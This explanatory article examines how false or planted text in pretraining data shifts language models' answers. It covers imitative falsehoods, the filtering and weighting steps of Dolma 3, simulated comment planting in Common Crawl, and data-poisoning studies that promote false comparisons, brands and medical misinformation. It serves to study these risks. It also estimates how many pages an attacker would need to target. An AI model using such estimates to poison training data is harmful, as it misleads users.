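Vote splitting does not help the correct answer when many people make the same mistake. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

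Lin and colleagues call such answers *imitative falsehoods*, meaning false answers that are likely given the training text. A larger model reproduces that text more accurately, so it should repeat popular mistakes more often. In terms of the balance formula, the models' answers suggest that false documents outnumber correct ones on these questions, but this is an inference, not a count of documents. The score of 58% is also a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions, because Lin and colleagues wrote the test questions to expose this weakness and filtered out many that GPT-3 consistently got right.

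These results are now five years old, and larger models no longer always do worse. In *ConflictScore* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 85.03 when it rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA questions with the help of retrieved documents. The score therefore does not measure stored knowledge alone. It rose only to 85.19 when a model first judged how trustworthy the documents were.

### Can a model learn which authors are reliable?

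A model that repeats a popular mistake may also have learned the correct answer. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, fine-tuned the Alpaca model on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. An automated judge rated 39.0% of its answers truthful before fine-tuning and 74.4% after, although the training questions were unrelated to the test questions. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced the share to 9.8%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not improve it.

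Joshi and colleagues propose that models learn to distinguish kinds of author. Reliable writers share features such as a formal style, so a model can learn to imitate reliable writers in general. Fine-tuning would then only need to teach it to answer as they do. But some of the improvement from fine-tuning may be specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, within the margin of error.

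Joshi and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model on equations labelled by author. Each mathematical symbol had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version, some authors were reliable about every symbol and others about none. The model could then predict how an author would use a symbol that it had never seen that author use. In another version, each of the main authors was reliable about only some symbols. The model then tended to give false answers even for the most reliable author.

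This account only works if false statements tend to appear together. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in news articles with labels for each event mentioned. About 2.1% of the mentions had the label "certainly false", and two mentions from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. However, labels of this type are an imperfect substitute for a count of false claims, because they usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they can mark a correct report that something did not happen.

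Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a very small model on texts that each contained two facts, either both correct or both random. The model first memorised the correct facts. It later learned to recognise when the first fact in a text was wrong, and then became less confident in its memorised answer for the second. Recognising unreliable texts in this way lowers the loss by up to

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

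bits per prediction of the second fact, where $\rho$ is the share of texts that are correct. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are correct but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, so a model has less to gain from spotting unreliable texts when they are rare.

In this experiment, the "correct" answer was the one that appeared most often for each subject. A model that learned in the same way from ordinary text would treat a misconception as correct if most documents repeated it, and would become less confident after reading a document that contradicted it.

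## How do source weighting and filtering change the balance?

The balance formula counts every document once, but a model trains on some documents several times and never on most of the pages that a crawler collected. Before training starts, developers decide which documents to repeat or exclude, and their decisions can change which answer has the majority.

### Counting documents by how often the model sees them

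Let $w_i$ be the number of times that training draws document $i$. A page that the developers discard has a weight of 0, and an article that the model sees seven times has a weight of 7. Each appearance pushes the scores as a separate document would, so the probability of the false answer settles at

$$p = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{false}} w_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{false}} w_i + \sum_{i \in \text{correct}} w_i}$$

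If every weight is 1, this is the earlier formula, $F/(F+C)$.

Suppose 20 web pages give the wrong founding year for a small company and five articles in reference works give the right one. If each document counts once, the wrong year has a probability of 80%. If the developers include the reference works seven times, the five articles count as 35 documents, and the probability of the wrong year falls to 20/55, or 36%.

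Suppose that the web pages are right and the five articles are wrong, perhaps because they were copied from each other. Repetition then raises the probability of the wrong year from 20% to 35/55, or 64%, which makes the most probable answer false.

A weight of 7 may overstate the effect somewhat. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later model in the OLMo series, cites earlier research in which repeating documents more than a few times brought rapidly diminishing returns.

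### From the web to the training set

The same report describes how the developers turned a large part of the web into Dolma 3, a pretraining collection of 5.93 trillion tokens. To see how each step affects a false claim, imagine that a fluent article on a business blog and a page of garbled spam both say Microsoft began in 1972.

Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The developers used 104 of its releases, up to the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. Crawlers don't check content, so both pages are included. But the archive misses sites that block crawlers, and if a newspaper with the correct year blocks them, its article adds no support for that year.

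Text extraction then discards menus, page code and other clutter, removing claims only because of their format. For example, Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because these load through scripts that Common Crawl does not run.

Next, rule-based filters removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and non-English pages, leaving 38.8 billion documents. These rules would probably catch the spam page, but they would not catch the blog article. A blocklist could exclude sites known for false claims, but this one targeted spam and adult content.

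Removing duplicates reduced the collection to 9.7 billion documents. The developers deleted exact copies, then near-identical ones, then long passages that recurred across pages. This changes the balance a good deal but favours neither true nor false claims. A false press release on 2,000 sites is reduced to one document, and so is a correct agency report printed by 2,000 newspapers. But 2,000 articles that give the year in their own words all remain. Among near-identical pages, the developers kept the most recently crawled one, so an older version can be replaced by a corrected page or by one with a new error.

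Other developers treat duplicates differently. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, describes using copying as a sign of quality and repeating a document ten times if it had more than 1,000 duplicates. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual collection, reports that the most heavily copied documents are generally worse and argues for repeating them less. The press release would appear ten times in one training set and considerably fewer times in the other.

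After removing duplicates, the Dolma 3 developers sorted web pages into 24 topics and scored their quality with a small classifier. They had trained it to distinguish chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text, so it gives higher scores to text that resembles a helpful answer. The blog article should therefore score about as well with 1972 in it as with 1975. In a simulation by Graf and colleagues, a page with the comment that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the Dolma 3 quality filter with a score about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

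The developers then chose *mixture weights*, which determine how much text to draw from each source and topic. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, compared them on benchmarks and calculated which mixture should do best. Since some benchmarks test knowledge, a source full of errors could in principle be given less weight. But the method adjusts whole sources and topics, so it can't reduce the weight of one false page alone.

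Within each web topic, the developers dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In the report's example, the bottom 40% disappears and the top 5% appears seven times. If the blog article is in the top 5%, its wrong year now has a weight of 7.

The last step is *synthetic rewriting*, in which a language model turns existing text into new training text. It is used heavily in *midtraining*, a shorter stage that follows the main run. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, and 5.9% of them came from multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from Reddit posts and comments on academic subjects. Unless GPT-4o-mini detected a commenter's mistake, that mistake could be marked as the correct answer to one of these questions.

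To test whether rewriting removes planted text, Graf and colleagues inserted several kinds of text into web pages and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the pages, but claims that one brand or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

This pipeline removes the spam page because of how it is written, and it may give the blog article more influence than it had on the web.

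### How much does Wikipedia count?

Developers are often said to give reference works extra weight, but Dolma 3 does not do so for Wikipedia. The last column of this table divides the tokens in the training mixture by the tokens available, which gives the average weight of each source:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
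| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

Individual web pages have weights from 0 to 7, so a page in the top quality group can count about ten times as much as an average Wikipedia article. With these weights, five correct Wikipedia articles would have a combined weight of 3.4 and 20 false pages in the top group would have 140, so the false answer would get a probability of about 98%.

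Wikipedia got more weight in midtraining than in the main run. Another language model, Qwen2.5, turned Wikipedia passages into 3.0 billion tokens of questions and answers, more than the original articles supplied to the whole main run. These questions and answers made up 3% of midtraining, while the articles made up 0.04% of the main mixture. If a passage was wrong, the answers written from it are probably wrong too.

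Other mixtures come closer to the usual assumption. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to choose mixture weights, raised Wikipedia from its natural share of 0.16% of the data to 1.8% in one experimental mixture and 1.2% in another, increases of about eleven and seven times. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed text, reports that the last phase of its model's training gave news articles and textbooks a weight of 2, ordinary web pages 0.3 and one large set of academic papers 0.1, so a false sentence would count twenty times as much in a textbook as in one of those papers.

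Wikipedia's editors correct many errors, but a model trains on a *snapshot*, a copy of every article at one moment. The snapshot in Dolma 3 dates from March 2023, more than two years before the Olmo 3 report. An error that editors fixed a day after the copy would still be in the training data, so the model's exposure depends on how many errors are present at the time of the copy. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, drew attention to this kind of weakness. Graf and colleagues cite it as having shown that attacks through well-known sources such as Wikipedia are feasible.

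### Could planted comments reach a training set?

Graf and colleagues object that Wikipedia is a tiny part of modern training data, making up 0.067% of the documents available for Dolma 3. They looked instead at readers' comments, which let people put text on pages they do not own.

In 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl, they found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced comments in the archived copies with their own text, so the experiment was a simulation and changed no real website. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still carried one passed the filters from Dolma 3. Together, these figures give

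$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. If someone tried to comment on every page in the crawl, roughly one page in 750 would carry the comment into the training set. Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents.

The estimate is probably too high, because the 3.4% includes pages that show comments but don't let strangers add one. In a larger count from the same study, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, about 23%, had a comment form open to people without an account. If only those pages can be used and they pass the filters as often as the others, the overall figure falls to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. Moderators and spam protection would reduce it further.

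Wikipedia's articles cover millions of subjects, while planted comments could all repeat the same claim. A familiar fact would still be hard to overturn. If 0.13% of attempts get into the data, matching 10,000 correct pages about Microsoft's founding would require attempts on more than seven million pages. Planting 250 documents, the number Souly and colleagues needed for their trigger phrase, would require attempts on about 190,000 pages.

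About 6% of the pages with a planted comment passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the planted comments do not seem to have been the main reason pages were removed. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate. The filters score the whole page, so a short comment has little effect.

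### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items. In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported an audit of Common Crawl in *Pravda in the pipeline*. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly release contains around two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

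A crawled page affects a model's answers only if it passes the developers' filters and training on it changes an answer. DFRLab could not test either step for Pravda because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Dolma 3 stops at the end of 2024, so it can include only the start of the increase. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that the articles will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites the finding about 250 documents in support, but that experiment used a trigger phrase.

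DFRLab tested older propaganda by giving the model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian influence operation, but the model reproduced none of the material tested. It did reproduce, almost word for word, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. For several sites from Glassbridge, a network that distributes Chinese state media, Common Crawl had archived only empty pages because the sites load their text through scripts.

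A model that has memorised the RT article might not repeat its claim when someone asks about biolabs. A model can also learn a claim from many pages without memorising any of them, so failing to recite an article doesn't prove that the model is safe. A better test would be to train a model with and without the propaganda and compare the answers to the same questions.

Based on the balance formula, the effect would probably be largest on subjects that other outlets rarely cover, and DFRLab says there is little non-Russian reporting on the biolabs claim. Pravda pages can also reach chatbots through web search, whether or not they were in the training data.

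### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Developers set some weights, but training might add others. If pages from one site usually agree with the rest of the data, a model might learn more from each new page on that site. The domain name, such as wikipedia.org, would be an obvious cue for recognizing the site.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024), an early source for this idea, found that models stored much less of the useful information in their training text when seven-eighths of that text was junk. This reduction was smaller when every useful text began with a special token, standing in for a domain name. The paper concludes that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them. But *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes that the experiment used only two synthetic sources and no real web addresses. The junk also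 didn't contradict the useful text, so the models never had to choose between conflicting answers.

In later experiments, researchers placed each page's real web address before its text. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the domain name alone improved benchmark scores, though by less than the full address did. Better scores do not show that a model favors the more reliable site when two sites disagree.

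*Taken out of context* (2023) tested what models learn when sources in the fine-tuning data disagree. Two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described the same chatbots differently, and further examples without a named source agreed more often with one of them. The models learned to give that source's answer. Li and colleagues later obtained a similar result with invented newspapers.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a source's record of accuracy also affects what a model learns from it later. They gave famous people aliases and fine-tuned a model on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random label standing for the source. The training text also included questions and answers about the aliases. These answers always agreed with the definitions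 that had one label and never with those that had a second label.

In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions, each with one of the two labels, but no questions or answers. Nothing in the new text showed which source was right, yet the model afterwards did better on questions about aliases defined by the previously reliable source. The difference was small. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

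The researchers also made the labels less reliable, so that the better source was sometimes wrong and the worse one sometimes right. When the better source was still usually right, the model absorbed its false definitions more than the worse source's true ones. This resembles the example of the five mistaken reference articles, except that here the model learned during training to give one source extra weight, rather than the developers setting that weight.

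When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new label than on those from the reliable source, which does not fit a simple account of learned trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. The model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable source, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

More realistic signs of credibility had little effect in *Believe It or Not*, which fine-tuned models on documents that supported a false claim. The models accepted the claim about equally often whether the documents were rewritten to mention well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic. All the documents agreed with each other, so the experiment does not rule out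 that trusted names matter when sources disagree.

Models can also fail to take a source's reliability into account when the prompt names the source. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers. They then told the models that one of 132 news sites had given a particular figure, and asked again. How far a model changed its answer depended very little on the site's reliability and about twice as much on its popularity. Newer and larger models were no better.

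Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave more weight to newspapers than to social media users, so they may be better at telling broad types of source apart than at telling good news sites from bad ones. Simple instructions, such as asking a model to rate the site's reliability before answering again, improved the results in the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues.

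## How much false text shifts a model during pretraining?

A false page that passes the filters still competes with the rest of the training text on its subject. Three research groups measured the effect by training models from scratch on text containing false or slanted claims but no trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted false comparisons, such as one between the areas of Texas and California. Graf and colleagues planted recommendations of one company over its rival. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted fake medical articles.

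In all three studies, the models shifted towards the planted claims, and in two of them this happened even when the planted text made up only 0.001% of the training data. In a large training set, 0.001% can be many documents, and it can include nearly all the documents on a narrow question. These results therefore don't necessarily show that a few false documents can outweigh many correct ones.

### What 0.001% amounts to

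A poisoning rate converts into a number of documents as follows:

$$\text{false documents} = \frac{\text{poisoning rate} \times \text{training tokens}}{\text{tokens per false document}}$$

The largest model that Graf and colleagues trained had 1.3 billion parameters and saw about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% was 520,000 tokens. The planted texts were questions with answers, averaging 37.5 words or roughly 50 tokens. The model therefore saw about 10,000 of them, all promoting the same company. The table applies the formula to all three studies, assuming that the short conversations Zhang and colleagues planted also averaged 50 tokens:

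| Models | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | Planted tokens | Planted texts, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues, 65 million parameters | 2.6 billion | 0.001% | 26,000 | 520 on one pair of rivals |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 10,400 on one pair of rivals |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 1.04 million on one pair of rivals |
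| Zhang and colleagues, all sizes | 100 billion | 0.1% | 100 million | 2 million on 100 comparisons |
| Alber and colleagues, 1.3 billion | 31.4 billion | 1% | 314 million | 520,000 on ten medical terms |
| Alber and colleagues, 4 billion | 104.7 billion | 0.001% | 1.05 million | 1,700 on vaccines |

In a full-sized training run, the same rate means far more documents. If a model trains on ten trillion tokens, 0.001% is 100 million tokens, or two million short texts. Suppose they all say that Microsoft began in 1972. Because almost all the training text is about other subjects, they could be a tiny share of the total and still outnumber the 10,000 correct pages by 200 to 1. The balance formula would then give the wrong year a probability of 99.5%.

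In the earlier example of 250 false pages among 10,000 correct ones, the false pages would make up about 0.0000001% of ten trillion tokens if each were as short as one of these texts. That is 8,000 times less than the lowest rate in the table. So an experiment at 0.001% can show that a large amount of one-sided text shifts a model, but it doesn't test whether a few false documents can do so against many correct ones. Two million planted comments would also be hard to get into a training set. At the inclusion rate of 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimated, someone would have to try to plant comments on about 1.5 billion pages.

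### False comparisons in models of up to 7 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. For the belief-manipulation test, they chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things that can be compared factually. For the factual pairs, they always promoted the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, with answers for both sides. The researchers scattered conversations based on 40 of these questions through the training text and kept the other 10 for testing.

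Zhang and colleagues then turned the models into chatbots, first by fine-tuning them on example replies and then by training them to favour the better of two replies. After each step, the poisoned models still preferred the promoted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The researchers did not measure these preferences before fine-tuning, so how much each step weakened the effect is unknown.

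The size of the effect appears only in charts, on a scale that ends at an increase of 25 percentage points. Whether an increase of that size changes the model's usual answer depends on how often the model preferred the false answer before. If a clean model preferred it in 30% of tests, an increase of 20 points would make it prefer each answer half the time.

The poisoned models could also write false answers of their own. The 7-billion-parameter chatbot, when asked whether Texas is larger than California, replied that Texas is slightly smaller and gave an invented area for each state. This is one selected example, and the study did not count how often such replies occurred.

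Of the three studies, this one comes closest to testing whether pretraining on false text can overturn established facts, but the facts it tested are rarely stated outright on the web. Many pages give the height of Everest, for example, but few compare it with Mont Blanc. A clean model usually has to work out the comparison from separate facts, while a poisoned one has read the wrong answer directly. If the 100 comparisons shared the planted text equally, each false claim appeared in about 20,000 conversations, with every question repeated around 500 times. A founding year, which thousands of pages state outright, should be harder to change.

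The models may not have learned the correct facts very well either. They were trained on only about 5% of the data used for the original OLMo models and averaged 47% to 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 56% and 63% for two fully trained OLMo models. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, they scored 21% to 25%, about the same as guessing.

Zhang and colleagues found effects at 0.001%, but only for the attack that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. They tested belief manipulation only at 0.1%, so their study provides no evidence that 0.001% is enough to change a belief.

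The argument that an attacker could control 0.1% of the training text relies on Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the original OLMo data. An earlier estimate suggested that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia at the moment it is copied, which would be almost 0.3% of the training text. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of the Dolma 3 mixture, where the same calculation gives about 0.003%. Reaching either figure would also require every edit to promote the attacker's chosen claims.

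### Rival companies at three poisoning rates

Graf and colleagues reused three of these product pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company, planted 40 of them and tested with the other 20. They trained separate models for each pair, so all the planted text in a run promoted the same company. The rest came from the web pages in Dolma 3, at about 40 tokens per parameter. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often a model preferred the promoted company, compared with a clean model of the same size:

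| Parameters | At 0.001% | At 0.01% | At 0.1% | At 0.1%, after fine-tuning | Share of the 0.1% effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Larger models trained on more text, so a rate of 0.001% gave the largest model 20 times as many planted texts as the smallest. This may be why the effect at that rate appears to grow with model size. When the results from before fine-tuning are sorted by the number of planted texts instead of the rate, the effect increases almost without exception. About 500 planted texts moved the preference by 3 points, 5,000 to 6,000 by 10 or 11 points, and more than 50,000 by 18 to 21 points.

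The balance formula doesn't easily explain this pattern. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were trained on similar numbers of planted texts, roughly 5,200 and 5,700. The larger model was also trained on eleven times as much ordinary text, which should have included more pages about Boeing and Airbus, yet its preference shifted slightly more. Perhaps ordinary pages rarely include a judgment about which company is better, so adding more of them does little to counter the planted texts. Larger models may also learn more from each text, which would hide the effect of the extra ordinary text. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because model size and the amount of text increased together.

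The effect also stopped growing. With more than a million planted texts, the largest model still preferred the promoted company in only 71.5% of tests. If those texts had almost no competition, the formula would predict a figure close to 100%. This may be because the model memorised the 40 repeated texts, each of which it saw about 26,000 times, without learning a preference that carried over to new questions. A real attacker would probably need more varied text anyway, because deduplication can remove repeated copies from training data.

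Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples weakened the effect in every model. The fall from about 40% of the effect retained to under 15% applies only to the 0.1% rate. At 0.001%, the smallest model retained 60% and the two largest retained 14% and 21%. These percentages are rough because each average uses 60 test questions and some of the remaining effects are only one or two points.

Part of the apparent loss may come from a change in the test. Before fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues asked questions in the same format as the planted text. Afterwards they used the finished chatbot's format, which was not in the planted text. A model could keep a preference but show it less readily when the format changes.

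The format of the planted text made little difference before fine-tuning. Conversations, question-and-answer pairs and plain text without labels all moved preferences by 17 to 21 points at the 0.1% rate. After fine-tuning, the plain text still had an effect of 9 points in the smallest model but none in the largest. Plain text looks most like an ordinary comment and would be the hardest to filter out, so the lack of effect in the largest model is somewhat reassuring. That result may not hold for even larger models, since Zhang and colleagues found effects that survived fine-tuning at up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear relation to size. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, which could explain the disagreement.

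Shifts in a model's preference between rival brands provide little evidence about how false text affects its answers on well-supported facts, because the clean models had no settled answer to overturn. A model might assign a somewhat higher probability to "Boeing is better" than to "Airbus is better" and still decline to choose when a user asks. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap between direct comparisons and later choices.

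### Fake medical articles

Alber and colleagues had their models write freely, which is closer to how people use them. They used GPT-3.5 to generate 5,000 fake articles on each of 30 terms, ten from each of three areas. They mixed these articles, which averaged 600 tokens, into the Pile, a public collection of training text. They then trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, all with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens each. Fake articles made up 0.5 or 1% of the poisoned models' training text, so each article appeared about five or ten times on average.

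People measured the damage by reviewing hundreds of passages that the models wrote to continue short prompts, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks". According to TechSpot, the poisoned models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects. The balance formula would not predict the increase on other subjects, because it counts only documents on the same question. Perhaps the models learned to imitate unreliable medical writing in general, as Joshi and colleagues' account of reliable and unreliable authors would suggest.

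Alber and colleagues then lowered the rate in models with 4 billion parameters, trained on 104.7 billion tokens. The lowest rate that significantly increased harmful responses was 0.001%. According to a passage of the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this meant replacing one million tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The quoted sentence doesn't specify whether this means 4.8 percentage points or a relative increase. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same rate. Both figures could be correct, since TechSpot's is a total rather than an increase.

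This is the strongest evidence among the three studies that a modest number of false documents can do harm on a familiar subject. Much reliable writing about vaccines exists, and most mentions of medical concepts in the Pile come from PubMed, a database of medical research. A small increase in harmful passages is still compatible with the balance formula. If vaccines hypothetically took up 0.02% of the training text, the fake articles would make up about 5% of the text on that subject. A model that samples its answers would then sometimes repeat the false claims, even though correct ones remained more probable.

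It is also unclear how many correct documents competed with the false ones. A fake article about a well-known vaccine can invent a side effect that no other page mentions, so almost no correct text addresses that claim even though much has been written about the vaccine. Reviewers judged whether passages were harmful, which is broader than whether a model repeated a particular planted claim. The results therefore don't show how many fake articles it took to outweigh a given number of correct ones.

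Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, where the study's senior researcher works. The tests included medical exam questions, which Alber and colleagues scored by finding the answer choice with the highest probability. A model can pass such a test and still occasionally write a false passage, because the score depends only on its most probable answer. The benchmarks may also have contained few questions about the planted claims. The team trained its own models and did not alter GPT-4 or LLaMA 2, although NYU Langone wrote in its summary that the team injected misinformation into both.

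Attempts to repair the models had no significant effect. Alber and colleagues told the model poisoned at 0.001% to follow the best medical evidence, and in a separate test gave it relevant PubMed abstracts. They also fine-tuned a model poisoned at 0.1% on 16,407 medical questions with answers. These models only continued text and had not been trained to follow instructions, so a finished chatbot might benefit more. The initial increase at 0.001% was also so small that a successful repair could be hard to detect.

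Checking the finished text worked better. Comparing the statements in each passage with a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, though about one in five flagged passages was a false alarm.

Alber and colleagues also estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, which trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, according to TechSpot. That figure keeps the rate at 0.001%. Using the same rate is reasonable if correct writing about vaccines grows in proportion to the training set, because the false share of vaccine text then stays the same. If the effect depends mainly on the number of false articles, as the results for rival companies suggest, fewer might be enough. Nobody has tested which of these assumptions holds for medical claims.

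### False and correct documents have not been varied separately

No published pretraining experiment seems to vary the number of false documents and the number of correct ones independently. Even contradictions within training data have received little attention, and Pham and colleagues knew of only two notable earlier studies of how models handle them. One of these, by Li and colleagues, came close to such an experiment by using invented newspapers, but it varied only the ratio of support for conflicting claims and relied on fine-tuning.

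Other experiments don't answer the question either, for different reasons. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* varied the number of false documents, and Churina and colleagues varied their share, but both started with models that had already learned from an unknown number of correct documents. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* trained models from scratch, but it mainly varied the kind of error at a fixed frequency, and it used mathematics problems, where a model can get the answer from a general rule.

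A direct test would need at least two comparisons. The first would keep the ratio of false to correct documents constant, for example 250 to 1,000 for some facts and 2,500 to 10,000 for others. The balance formula gives the false answer a probability of 20% in both cases, so a clearly larger effect for the facts with 2,500 false documents would show that the number of false documents matters beyond their share. The second would hold the false documents at 250 and increase the correct ones from 250 to 25,000. If the formula holds, the probability of the false answer should fall from 50% to about 1%.

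Such a test should take little computing time, since Graf and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four computing nodes. A single run could test many combinations of false and correct documents, because each invented fact can have its own number of each. The researchers would know both numbers exactly and could count the answers the model writes as well as its preferences. Real facts would need a separate test, since other pages support them indirectly. For example, pages about the height of Everest support the claim that it is taller than Mont Blanc.

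## Why are rare topics easier to corrupt?

Suppose five documents give a small company's correct founding year and 20 give the same wrong one. The balance formula then assigns the wrong year a probability of 80%. If there were 10,000 correct pages, as in the Microsoft example, the same 20 documents would give the wrong year a probability of only 0.2%.

### Obscure details about famous subjects

A question can have few documents even when its subject is famous. A great many pages discuss Microsoft, but perhaps only five give the address of its first office, and the rest do nothing to contradict a false address. With hypothetical counts, the formula gives:

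| Question | Correct documents | Probability of the false answer, with 20 false documents | False documents needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Microsoft start? | 10,000 | 0.2% | 10,001 |
| What was the address of its first office? | 5 | 80% | 6 |
| What causes a certain invented disease? | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The invented disease is a data void because no reliable text about it exists. The 100% is a little misleading, since the formula doesn't account for a model answering that it has no information about the disease.

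There is some evidence that having many documents about a subject doesn't help a model with a detail that almost none of them contain. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. Models were more accurate when this count was higher. When subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy.

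Rare topics are also the normal case. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of one OLMo model. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and the vast majority appear far less. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern among 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works. The frequency of the concept at rank $k$ was roughly proportional to

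$$k^{-1.23}$$

so the thousandth concept appears about 4,900 times less often than the first.

### What models know about rare topics

In the study by Kandpal and colleagues, BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. These counts overstate how many documents state the fact. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer, so probably only three or four of the ten documents state the fact.

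To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers took a sample of questions, deleted every relevant document (about 30% of the training set), and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy dropped significantly on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, which the original model already answered badly. People given the background text did best on these rare questions, so the questions weren't harder in themselves.

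Collecting more web text may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues ranked questions by how many relevant documents each had in five large collections, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. So a topic that is rare in one developer's training data is probably rare in other developers' data too.

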